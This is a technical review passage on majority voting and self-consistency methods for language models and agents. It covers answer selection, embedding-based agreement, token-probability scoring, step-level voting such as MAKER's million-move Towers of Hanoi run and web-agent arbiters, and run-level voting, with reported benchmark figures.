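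TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to asking for advice, because its answers can't be counted. The method raised PaLM 2-L's truthfulness from 62.1% under greedy decoding to 67.7%. A version of GPT-3 trained to predict human ratings judged the responses, and its predictions are right about 90 to 95% of the time. At least one of the eight samples was truthful for 93.8% of the questions, so on about a quarter of the questions the model chose an untruthful response when a truthful one was available. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most consistent response isn't necessarily the best one.

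They also shuffled the responses into five random orders, and the scores varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points or less. This is weaker evidence that order doesn't matter than it seems, because an average can stay the same while individual selections change. A later section covers the effect of order when a model chooses between options directly.

Two other findings raise doubts about whether the selection is really a vote. Accuracy on GSM8K was lower with 16 samples than with eight, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and counts imperfectly. Consistent with this, its selections matched an exact count less often at 16 samples than at eight, although some of the mismatches were harmless because two answers had tied and the model chose the other one.

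Chen and colleagues' second finding came from asking the model to pick the "most detailed" summary instead of the most consistent one. For government reports, this raised the chosen summary's word overlap with one written by an expert from 40.2 to 42.4 on ROUGE-1. For television episodes, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 31.7 to 33.0, although a measure of similarity in meaning stayed at 58.3. The steps were otherwise the same, but frequency no longer decided the outcome. A developer could just as easily ask for the most cautious or the most polite response. The method is therefore a form of voting only when the instruction asks for the most consistent response and the model follows it.

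### Whether the model really picks the majority

In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded how often the selected response belonged to the largest group of matching answers. They found this group by exact matching for short answers and had GPT-4.1 identify it for long ones.

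Universal self-consistency picked a member of the largest group 88.2% of the time on short answers and 79.6% on long ones. The paper's results for picking a response at random, averaged in the same way, are 85.0% and 76.0%, because the largest group often contains most of the samples. Compared with random selection, universal self-consistency therefore removed only about a fifth of the misses on short answers and 15% on long ones.

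The largest of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, did better. On competition mathematics, it picked a member of the largest group 91.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a random pick, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.2%. Over six short-answer tests, the 70B model averaged 82.5% accuracy with universal self-consistency and 82.7% with counting. The 8B model averaged 64.3% with a single sample, 67.7% with universal self-consistency and 72.2% with counting, so universal self-consistency gave it less than half the gain that counting did.

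However, a method can give more accurate answers while finding the majority less often. On TruthfulQA with the 70B model, universal self-consistency gave truthful answers 50.6% of the time, compared with 48.8% for Oh and Lee's own method, described below. Yet universal self-consistency picked from the largest group in only 86.5% of cases, compared with 94.1% for Oh and Lee's method. Oh and Lee attribute such gains to biases in how a method scores responses. The model may have partly chosen the response it judged to be true. That helps if the aim is a better answer, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which decision the model usually makes.

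In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (June 2026), Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each select among their own responses, with up to 256 samples. On programming problems, Llama's accuracy was 66.0% for a random sample, 70.0% when it selected among eight, and 67.5% when it selected among 128. On news summaries, selection did worse than picking at random for both models at almost every number of samples. For example, Llama's ROUGE-1 score was 28.2 when it selected among 16 samples and 29.2 for a random one. On mathematics, the responses were so long that only 16 fit in the prompt for Llama and eight for Qwen.

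These recent tests all used open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and a leading model of 2026 may well count better. A developer can find out by running the selector on questions with short answers, which a program can also count, and checking how often the selector and the program agree. That comparison should include the random pick.

Even a perfect selector would return only the winning answer. Its output is the same whether all eight samples agreed or the winner led by one vote. Chen and colleagues list this lack of a confidence measure as a limitation of their method. The selector also requires another model call, which is covered in the section on costs.

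Researchers still use the method, sometimes for training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a version that rewards agreement among a model's own responses. When the answers come from a fixed set, a program counts them. When they are free text, a language model selects the most consistent response, and responses that match it exactly get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Since free-text responses rarely match exactly, one that says the same thing in other words usually gets 0.

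### Running programs and comparing their output

Unlike advice, programs and database queries can be run and compared by their output. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, treated two programs as the same if they gave the same output on every test input tried. They didn't need to know the correct output. A program that crashed matched nothing, not even another program that crashed. Ties for the most matches went to the program the model had given the highest probability.

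With 25 samples from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, this method raised accuracy on a set of database questions from 50.8% under greedy decoding to 63.6%. It treats programs as the same answer if their outputs match on inputs that somebody has chosen, and the main tests used only one input per problem. If that input were a list of three positive numbers, two sorting programs that agree on it but differ on an empty list would count as two votes for one answer.

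Running a candidate answer to see what it does is also risky when it has side effects. Shi and colleagues found it too difficult to run a set of terminal commands in an isolated environment, so they compared the text of the commands instead. The selected commands scored 58.5 for similarity to the reference command. Agents' actions raise the same difficulty, since an agent can't send six versions of an email to find out which ones have the same effect. The next section covers voting on such actions, including the use of scores based on token probabilities.

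### Counting shared words

Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, put several of these methods into one formula. Each of m responses gets a score equal to its average similarity to the others:

score(i) = (1 / (m − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Sim(i, j)

The method selects the response with the highest score. If Sim is 1 for identical final answers and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary self-consistency. If Sim is instead 1 for programs with identical outputs and 0 otherwise, this is the method of Shi and colleagues. Sim can also take values between 0 and 1, which gives partial credit to responses that agree on some points.

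In one of the paper's examples, partial credit breaks a tie between three programs meant to remove from one text every character that appears in another. The first removes the characters but returns a list instead of a text. The second returns a text but removes nothing. The third does both correctly. No two programs are equivalent, so counting produces a three-way tie. But two programs return a text and two remove the characters, so only the third agrees with the majority on both properties. Jain and colleagues prove that if one response has the most common value on every property, choosing by highest average agreement will select it.

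The same rule gives a fourth result for the job offer. The four properties are the verdict and whether the answer sets a condition on each of salary, remote work and the starting date. Four of the six samples say "accept", and on each of the other three points, five of the six set no condition. Only the fourth answer, to accept without conditions, matches the majority on all four properties. Its average agreement with the others is 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the two answers that decline and 0.55 for the three with conditions. Unconditional acceptance therefore wins, although only one sample in six recommended it and the other three accepting samples each set a condition. The rule works for the program because a correct program needs both properties. In the advice, the verdict depends on the condition, but the rule counts them separately.

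Nobody has a list of the relevant properties for each question, so Jain and colleagues used shared words as a substitute. Their simplest score counts how many distinct tokens two responses have in common. With a later version of Codex, choosing responses by this score raised accuracy on a set of programming problems from 43.5% for a random sample to 53.9%. Giving less weight to words the model was unsure of, and to responses with a low average probability, raised it to 56.8%. The gains were smaller outside programming. On short news summaries, ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with the reference summary, rose from 19.7 to 21.0. Jain and colleagues suggest that a missing word is stronger evidence of a difference in meaning in code than in ordinary text.

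Word overlap can rate opposite decisions as more similar than equivalent ones. "Accept the offer" shares three words with "do not accept the offer" and only one with "take the job". The score also has no length correction, which was left out to discourage repetitive text, so a long response that mentions many considerations has an advantage over a short one with the same verdict.

For the factual questions in HotpotQA, whose answers are often short phrases inside longer responses, *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) uses a variant of self-consistency that finds stretches of text shared by several responses and counts how many responses contain each. This can work when the answer is a name, which people write in much the same way, but a recommendation has no such fixed form.

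### Learned measures of similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ontalvilla and colleagues sort the embeddings of the responses into clusters and return the response whose embedding is closest to the center of the largest cluster. The clusters depend on how the embedding model represents similarity and where the clustering program sets the boundaries between them.

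Ontalvilla and colleagues' results on 500 mathematics problems show that the embeddings depend on a response's reasoning and phrasing as well as its answer, so two responses with the same answer can end up apart. With 256 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 71.9% with exact counting, 69.2% when they embedded only the final answers, and 63.9% when they embedded the complete responses. Returning the response closest to the average of all embeddings also gave 63.9%, so clustering added nothing for Llama. For Qwen3 8B, clustering raised accuracy from 85.3% to 89.9%. They did not test agents or dialogue, and they name both as gaps.

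Oh and Lee's method, Latent Self-Consistency, trains embeddings to measure whether responses agree. They add six special tokens to the end of each finished response and use the model's internal representation of those tokens as the response's embedding. Training changes only the six tokens. It moves the embeddings of two responses to the same question closer together if their final answers match, and further apart if they don't. The labels come from mathematics, trivia and multiple-choice questions, where a program can extract the final answer. For half of the training data, Oh and Lee deleted the sentence that states the answer, so that the conclusion had to be inferred from the explanation.

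The trained tokens identified the majority far better than universal self-consistency. The response they selected belonged to the largest group in 97.8% of short-answer cases and 92.4% of long-answer ones. Accuracy on short answers was about the same as with counting (72.3% against 72.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, for example). On competition mathematics, a general-purpose embedding model scored 43.9%, against 52.6% for the trained tokens, but rose to 50.4% after the same kind of training. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the labels.

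This method treats two responses as the same if they resemble pairs that had the same final answer in training. It isn't clear how it would compare "accept" with "accept if they raise the salary", because none of the training questions has an answer with conditions. A developer could train it on advice, but would first have to label which recommendations count as the same. The method also needs the model's internal representations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

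Unlike universal self-consistency, Latent Self-Consistency produces a confidence score. On average, the score differed from actual accuracy by 5 percentage points on trivia questions, 14 on competition mathematics and 22 on the free-text answers to TruthfulQA. Exact counting had gaps of 4 points on trivia and 8 on mathematics. A developer who wants to act only when agreement passes a threshold would therefore have the least reliable scores on free-text answers, where counting fails.

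### Asking a model whether two answers mean the same

A model can also group the answers and leave the counting to a program or a fixed rule. *D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The system wrote three answers from the same stored notes, and a judge model decided whether at least two were equivalent. If so, the system returned one of the matching answers. Otherwise, it reread the whole conversation.

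The two-out-of-three rule hardly improved the answers. Their overlap with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 51.2 for a single answer to 51.3. Requiring all three to agree raised it to 53.5, and rereading the conversation for every question gave 55.3. You and colleagues suggest that the majority often settled too early on wrong answers. All three answers came from the same notes, so a missing detail could make all three wrong. The stricter rule probably did better because it sent more questions to the slower method.

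Judging answers in pairs can also leave it unclear how to group them. Suppose three samples recommend accepting the job with a raise of 5%, 8% and 11%, and the judge considers differences of up to three percentage points unimportant. The first answer then matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. The program may group all three together or group two and leave one out, depending on which pairs the developer compares and how the program joins them.

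### Voting on parts of an answer

Picking a single best response is harder when responses are long, because each may be right on some points and wrong on others. In *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) asked two Llama 2 models for short biographies and measured the share of correct facts. With universal self-consistency, the share rose from 53.2% to 53.5% for the smaller model and fell from 63.1% to 61.6% for the larger one.

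They then split ten responses into single facts and had the model check whether each of the other responses supported each fact. Choosing the response with the best-supported facts gave 58.2% for the smaller model and 66.5% for the larger. Writing a new biography from the best-supported facts gave 67.7% and 73.1%. The model itself judges agreement here, but only one statement at a time, which is easier than comparing ten whole texts.

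The facts in a biography can be true or false independently, since a wrong birthplace doesn't affect the year of a prize. But the parts of a recommendation often depend on each other, as the conditions in the job example do, so a new text built from the most common parts could recommend something that no sample recommended.

Combining responses is safer when a test can reject a bad combination. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), several agents describe in words the pattern behind a visual puzzle, and another agent reads all the descriptions and writes a program from them. It can follow a minority view if that seems better. The system then runs the program on the puzzle's solved examples to check whether it produces the right outputs. Someone deciding about a job has no solved examples against which to test a combined recommendation.

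## Voting on an agent's next action

An agent works through a task one action at a time, and a developer can hold a vote before each action. This step-level voting repeats four operations until the task ends.

1. Show the model the task, the current state (such as a web page or the output of the last command) and usually a history of earlier actions.
2. Sample several candidates for the next action.
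3. Count the votes and execute only the winner.
4. Start again from the new state.

With five candidates per step, a ten-step task takes 50 samples but only ten actions. Because the system never executes the losing candidates, they have no side effects, but the system can compare candidates only by their text.

Experiments on voting over actions have given very different results. In a 2024 study, voting barely helped agents that typed commands, shopped and did household chores. In a 2025 study, a small model using voting completed more than a million steps without an error.

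### Commands, purchases and household chores

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, tested voting on three simulated tasks, mainly with CodeLlama-34B, an open coding model from 2023. In Bash, the model writes a terminal command to fulfil a request, such as finding all files changed within the last hour. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated shop with 1.18 million products and buys one that fits a description. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does chores, such as cleaning a mug and putting it on a countertop. Some steps in the game have thousands of valid actions.

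The vote counted two actions as the same only if their text matched exactly, so `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` counted as different answers even though they do the same thing. When the model wrote five commands for a Bash request, 86% of the time no command had a majority. If all five commands differ, the result depends only on how the program breaks ties, so the vote is no better than picking one sample at random.

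ALFWorld was the only one of the three tasks with a vote at every step. Each Bash request took a single command. In WebShop, the agent went through the shop up to ten times, put a product in the cart each time, and then voted once on the product numbers.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues proposed a method called Soft Self-Consistency, which gives each candidate a score based on token probabilities and selects the highest score, without counting how often a candidate occurs. For Bash and ALFWorld, the score of an action y with n tokens is the mean probability of its tokens:

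score(y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, prompt)

For WebShop, the score is the lowest token probability in the whole sequence of actions, so a single unlikely token gives the sequence a low score. The mean and the minimum can select different actions. An action whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.7 by the mean and 0.3 by the minimum. An action with three tokens at 0.6 scores 0.6 by both rules, so the mean selects the first action and the minimum selects the second. Wang, Prasad and colleagues chose the rule for each task using a small separate set of examples. On 50 Bash requests, the success rate was 24% with the mean, 18% with the minimum and 20% with the vote.

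The table shows the percentage of test tasks that CodeLlama-34B completed successfully. Each figure is an average over three repetitions, followed by its standard deviation.

| Method | Samples | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 27.1 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 18.7 ± 2.1 |
| Vote | 10 | 28.7 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 5.3 | 20.5 ± 2.9 |
| Token probability | 5 | 28.2 ± 3.7 | 24.0 ± 2.0 | 22.7 ± 2.5 |
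| Token probability | 10 | 30.0 ± 2.4 | 24.6 ± 4.2 | 25.2 ± 3.2 |

Voting over ten samples added about two percentage points on each task, and scoring by token probability added more. But the tests were small, with 150 requests for Bash, 50 for WebShop and 134 for ALFWorld. Voting's gain on WebShop was a single purchase. With ten samples each, scoring beat voting by about two Bash commands, three WebShop purchases and six ALFWorld chores. Wang, Prasad and colleagues call their baseline greedy decoding, but their appendix gives it a temperature of 0.7, which would make it a single random sample.

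The WebShop comparison also gives the scoring method an advantage that has little to do with probabilities, because that method compared complete purchases, including color, size and other options, while the vote could choose only the product. After the vote, the agent picked the options in a single attempt, which often left the default settings in place. For a request for natural-looking hair extensions, the vote chose a suitable product, but only the scoring method could distinguish a purchase in the default pink from one in brown.

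A more basic objection is that a likely action isn't necessarily a good one. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to produce a piece of text, so a common command tends to score higher than a rare one that fits the request better. If the model's most likely action is wrong, scoring by probability tends to select it, as would a large vote. Scoring mainly helps when the samples vary too much for a count to identify the most likely action. The count held nearly all the useful information in the 2022 mathematics experiment, but it holds very little when commands rarely repeat.

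Some results suggest that the scores carry information about quality. Wang, Prasad and colleagues had GPT-4 write the candidates and CodeLlama-7B score them, which beat a vote over GPT-4's candidates by 4 percentage points on WebShop and 1.8 on Bash. CodeLlama-34B had a 30.0% success rate on Bash when its token probabilities were used as scores, and 27.6% when it was asked to state its confidence in words.

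### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested step-level voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for the 20 disks they used. A model that gets 99% of moves right would, on average, make its first mistake after about a hundred moves.

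The MAKER system makes each move a separate subtask. The model receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy for choosing the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model must move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it must make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the position that wins the vote goes into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out earlier moves, so a long history can't confuse the model.

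#### Voting until one answer leads by k

MAKER has no fixed number of votes per step. It keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule that Meyerson and colleagues call first-to-ahead-by-k voting. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

This is the earlier formula for the value of a margin, but with the margin set in advance, so a close vote continues until the lead reaches that margin.

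Meyerson and colleagues raise this probability to the power s to find the chance of completing s steps without a mistake. The table applies the formula to 1,048,575 steps with p = 0.99.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

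Raising the required lead by one vote divides the chance of a wrong move by about 99. A lead of three still allows about one mistake per million steps, so the whole solution usually fails, while a lead of four makes any mistake unlikely. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle such long tasks.

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a random selection of steps before choosing one. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, and calculated that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. By their formula, this requires an error rate below about 0.36%. The model's short responses were wrong on about 0.1% of steps, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with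 k = 3. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand wrong moves at that error rate.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, which saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had the lowest projected cost, but they found OpenAI's service more reliable for millions of requests. They sampled the first vote at each step at temperature zero and the later ones at 0.1. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

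#### Discarding suspicious responses

MAKER discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format instead of counting it as a vote. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to go over the same reasoning repeatedly. About one in ten responses longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. Few responses were that long, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate.

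The greater benefit of discarding long or misformatted responses was on steps where mistakes tended to repeat. If all steps had been equally difficult, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They found many more such steps when they accepted long responses and repaired formatting mistakes with a program, and fewer when they discarded these responses instead.

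The format check also tests part of the content, because the published program rejects any position that doesn't contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. A response that omits a disk is therefore never counted in the vote. Other tasks may not have such a simple test; for example, checking a shell command's syntax doesn't show whether it will delete the wrong folder.

#### The hardest step

Nearly every step was settled in three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. Because voting stops as soon as one answer leads by three, the right answer can have received at most 10 of them. The model was therefore much less reliable on this step than its average suggests. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason for such exceptions.

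The wrong votes at this step went to two answers. In the published examples of both, the model misread the order of the disks in the same way and moved disk 13 to the third peg, but recorded the resulting position differently. MAKER compares the move and the position together, so it counted these separately. If it had compared only the moves, the right move would have been at most two votes ahead after 18 votes, and might have been behind. Splitting votes between equivalent answers usually weakens good actions, as in the disk-space example, but here it weakened a repeated mistake.

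### One right move or many acceptable ones

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting in ways that shopping and shell commands don't. Once the strategy is fixed, every position has exactly one right move. The required format allows only one way to write that move and the resulting position, so right answers match exactly. The previous move and the current position are enough to choose the next move. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes MAKER as focused on "flawless execution of a known plan". An agent buying a product or repairing a program usually has to find the plan as well.

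The number of acceptable actions has a simple effect on the vote. Suppose a step has g equally good actions that the model samples equally often, and one bad action with probability e. Each good action then has probability (1 − e)/g, and the bad action is the most common one if

e > 1 / (g + 1)

If there is only one good action, the bad action needs more than 50% of the samples to win a vote over many samples. With four good actions it needs more than 20%, and with nine it needs more than 10%. The bad action can therefore win even when most of the samples are good actions.

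For example, suppose the bad action has a probability of 30% and each of four good actions has 17.5%. The table gives the percent chance that a good action wins, with ties settled at random. In the last column, a program groups the four good actions before counting.

| Samples | Counted separately | Grouped together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 78.4 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 83.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 |

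Voting can still work when many actions are acceptable. If every bad action is rarer than every good one, the vote will probably return a good action, and it doesn't matter which. But a bad action can win if the votes for good actions are split among many options while the same mistake repeats. For example, there may be many cautious ways to investigate a problem but only one obvious shortcut.

Meyerson and colleagues state informally that their method requires each step to be small enough that the model is likely to sample a correct solution and no incorrect solution is more likely. Tasks that might meet this condition include copying entries from one form to another, checking invoices against a written limit, and converting records to a fixed format. Choosing a product or writing an email usually doesn't meet it, unless the developer first reduces the choice to a short list such as "approve",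 "refuse" and "ask the customer". Someone then has to make sure the list contains a good action for every situation.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents break down the task itself. Some proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. Voters chose from a list, so the vote didn't depend on proposals having identical wording. With gpt-4.1-mini, the system scored 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. Choosing a decomposition is more open-ended than choosing a move in the Towers of Hanoi, but the final answer is still a single number.

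Even on a suitable task, it is hard to verify that the model's most likely answer is right at every step. Meyerson and colleagues could measure errors easily because a program can calculate the right move for any position. They tested 10,000 random steps and found none that gpt-4.1-mini got wrong twice in a row. However, a random sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step, such as step 10,241. If the most likely answer had been wrong on just one of the million steps, a higher k would have made failure more certain. Outside a puzzle, a developer would also need people or a reliable program to check which actions were right.

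Zero tolerance for mistakes is also unusual, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks can succeed despite a few errors. An agent that opens the wrong web page can often go back, so voting at every step may correct mistakes that would have done little damage.

### Web agents in 2026

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested step-level voting on agents that use websites. At each step, the agent reads a simplified version of the page's code and chooses one of eight kinds of action, such as clicking an element, typing text, scrolling or giving a final answer. The agents used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

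The experiments used two main sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks that usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, which take 17.4 steps on average, and another model judges success. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with different numbers of candidates per step.

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
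|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 43.2 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 43.0 | 15.1 |

On WebArena-Lite, voting over ten candidates solved about seven more tasks out of 165 than using a single candidate, and twenty candidates did no better than ten. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of candidates lowered the success rate, which fell from 22.6% to 15.1% on 300 tasks. These results come from a single pass through the tasks, but chance alone would not usually produce a fall that large.

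Voting raised the success rate on WebArena-Lite from 38.8% to 42.4%. A rough calculation gives a much larger gain if the agent's mistakes are independent. If every task takes ten steps, all ten must be right, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a success rate of 38.8% means 91% accuracy per step. With independent mistakes and only two options at each step, five votes would raise the accuracy per step to 99.4% and the success rate to 94%. Real tasks don't fit these assumptions, but the size of the gap suggests that many failures came from steps where the samples shared a mistake or split over several actions.

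#### Merging equivalent actions

Before counting votes, Lee and colleagues used a language model to merge actions with the same meaning. The final answers "N/A" and "Not found" counted as one, as did small variations in a search phrase. They instructed the model to keep actions separate if it was unsure. The model compared only actions of the same type on the same page element, so it couldn't merge clicks on two links that lead to the same page.

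Lee and colleagues tested the effect of merging on GoBrowse, a set of 341 easier tasks that take four to six steps. Without merging, success fell from 83.3% with one candidate to 80.1% with 32. With eight candidates, success was 83.3% without merging and 84.5% with it, a difference of about four tasks. With 16, it was 81.8% without merging and 82.1% with it, both lower than with one candidate. They conclude that merging is necessary for voting to work properly, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

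The losses on Online-Mind2Web occurred even with merging. Lee and colleagues suggest that votes still split between similar actions over these longer tasks. This is plausible because their system merges actions cautiously, but systematic errors could also explain the losses, since longer tasks have more steps where such errors can occur.

#### Letting the model choose among the candidates

Lee and colleagues also replaced the vote with an arbiter, another call to the same model that reads the page and the candidates and picks the action most likely to advance the task. This resembles universal self-consistency, except that the model is instructed to pick the best action instead of the most common one. With five candidates per step and an arbiter, the agent completed 42.8% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite, about the same as with the vote. On Online-Mind2Web it completed 27.4%, compared with 20.2%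 with the vote and 22.6% with a single sampled action. A majority vote among ten arbiters raised the results to 44.6% and 30.7%.

The arbiter sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote and chose a worse action. In one example, nine of ten candidates agreed, the arbiter chose the remaining one, and the task failed. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases in 495 attempts. The success rate was 46.9% when the arbiter never overruled a vote with a lead of more than 70 percentage points, and 35.0% when it did so at least once. Overruling may not have caused this difference, because a long and difficult attempt gives the arbiter more chances to overrule a vote and the agent more chances to fail.

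Their final method, CATTS, uses the arbiter only when the vote is close or widely spread, and otherwise executes the winning action. It completed 47.9% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. For both figures, Lee and colleagues tried several thresholds for calling the arbiter and picked the best one using the same tasks. Averaged over all the thresholds, success on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%. The results also vary erratically with the threshold. In the version that reached 47.9%, slightly lower and higher thresholds gave 45.5% and 44.2%. On Online-Mind2Web, Lee and colleagues emphasize a gain of 11.8 points over voting, but voting did worse there than a single action, over which CATTS gained 9.4 points.

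In the same study, Lee and colleagues ran a newer test of token probabilities. They adapted DeepConf, which discards candidates with low token-level confidence and gives more weight to the rest. Its best result on WebArena-Lite was 43.8%, compared with 43.2% for the plain vote. On Online-Mind2Web, its variants scored between 18.3% and 24.7%, all below the arbiter. Unlike Soft Self-Consistency, DeepConf still counts votes, so this test doesn't replicate the 2024 study. The results do suggest that using the model's action probabilities adds little for these agents, while looking at the page again sometimes helps.

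### When winning actions belong to different plans

A vote on the next action doesn't settle which plan the agent will follow. Suppose a website has become slow. An agent could restart the server, which would clear the fault, or first record the server's activity for an hour to find the cause. Recording wins a vote over seven samples by four to three, so the agent starts recording. It then draws seven new samples while the website is still slow. If four of them are for a restart, the agent restarts the server, which erases the recording. Each action made sense as part of a different plan, but together they delay the repair without revealing the cause.

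Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, explain that the actions in a plan depend on each other, unlike separate answers to one question, so an action can be checked against its neighbours but not on its own. In their mathematical model, separate verifiers check small groups of connected claims. For the slow website, a verifier could compare the restart with the previous action and detect the conflict. They assume that a verifier may fail to answer but never approves something wrong, which is a strong assumption if the verifier is a language model.

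The history in the prompt can prevent some of these conflicts if it includes the reason for switching on the recording, because later samples can then take that reason into account. Lee and colleagues' agent keeps its earlier reasoning in the history along with its actions. But samples can also vote for the same action for different reasons. Two samples might propose opening the account settings to change a password, and two others might propose opening them to delete the account. A program that compares only actions would count four votes for opening the settings, and the system's designer has to decide which reasoning to keep.

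An agent that takes one sample at each step can switch between plans, and voting can make this less likely. Suppose that at each of ten steps, whatever the agent has done before, a sample has a 60% chance of following one plan and a 40% chance of following another. With one sample per step, the agent follows the first plan for all ten steps 0.6% of the time. With 41 votes per step, it does so about 36% of the time. Voting causes trouble when the most common plan differs between steps, because a large vote will then reliably switch plans.

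MAKER avoids the problem by putting the same strategy into every prompt. A developer could similarly choose a plan at the start and take votes only on how to carry it out. The nearest test in Lee and colleagues' study used an agent that writes a plan before choosing an action. Sampling two plans and four actions for each gave 43.2% success on WebArena-Lite, the same as a vote over ten actions without separate plans. On GoBrowse, it lowered success from 83.3% to 80.6%.

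Lee and colleagues tested a method in which the model repeatedly merges and revises several candidate plans. It completed 35.2% of the tasks on WebArena-Lite, fewer than an agent that took one action at a time. Choosing the final plan at random gave the same result as using an arbiter, which suggests that merging the plans caused the poor result. Lee and colleagues suspect that an error in a merged plan affects every action that follows from it. The experiments measured only success rates, so they don't show how often ordinary step votes mix incompatible plans.

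Voting on the final answers of complete runs keeps each plan intact. However, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports gains of at most two percentage points from it, because an early wrong action can commit a whole run to the wrong path.

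## Voting over whole agent runs and holding back when they disagree

A developer can have an agent do the whole task several times and take a vote over the final answers, instead of voting before each action. In this run-level voting, each run starts from the same instructions and follows its own plan to the end. If the runs disagree too much, the system can give no answer and leave the decision to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction.

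In a vote over whole runs, the losing runs have already acted, unlike the losing candidates in a step-level vote. If the task is to reply to a customer, five complete runs send the customer five replies before the vote begins.

### When an agent can repeat a task

Run-level voting requires every run to start from the same situation. Aman Mehta met this condition in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* by giving agents tools that only search and read a fixed collection of texts. Mehta notes that a shared database that earlier runs have changed would violate it. For example, if the first run of a booking agent reserves the last seat on a train, the second run finds that train full and books a different one. A vote between these answers is weak evidence of which train the agent would usually choose.

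A developer can avoid this by resetting the environment between runs. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tested agents on desktop tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer. The best result came from running each task ten times, five with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5, and having GPT-5 pick the best run instead of a program counting votes. The tests left out eight tasks that need Google Drive credentials, because the sandbox had none. The developer also has to reproduce the result outside the sandbox afterwards. Copying a finished spreadsheet is easy, but repeating a purchase may fail if the price has changed.

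The results of the runs must also be comparable. *Explore Before Committing* (2026), a study of agents that do online research, counts votes when the answers can be compared directly. This works when a search ends in a name or a date, but not for long research reports, which the study grades against a list of criteria.

If the final action is irreversible, the developer can separate the decision from the action. For example, each run can investigate a refund request and end with a proposal to pay or refuse. The system then votes on the proposals and carries out the winning one once. This doesn't work if the agent has to act to continue. An agent that negotiates with a supplier needs a reply to its first message before it can write the second, so five runs would mean five negotiations with the same supplier.

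### Mehta's experiment with 8,000 runs

Mehta used 200 of the multi-document questions in HotpotQA. For each question the agent had ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and could search for titles, read a text or give its final answer. Four models from 2024 and 2025 attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta then repeatedly drew runs at random from each question's ten to find the accuracy of votes over fewer runs.

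The table gives percentages. The last two columns show what happens if the system answers only when three runs all agree.

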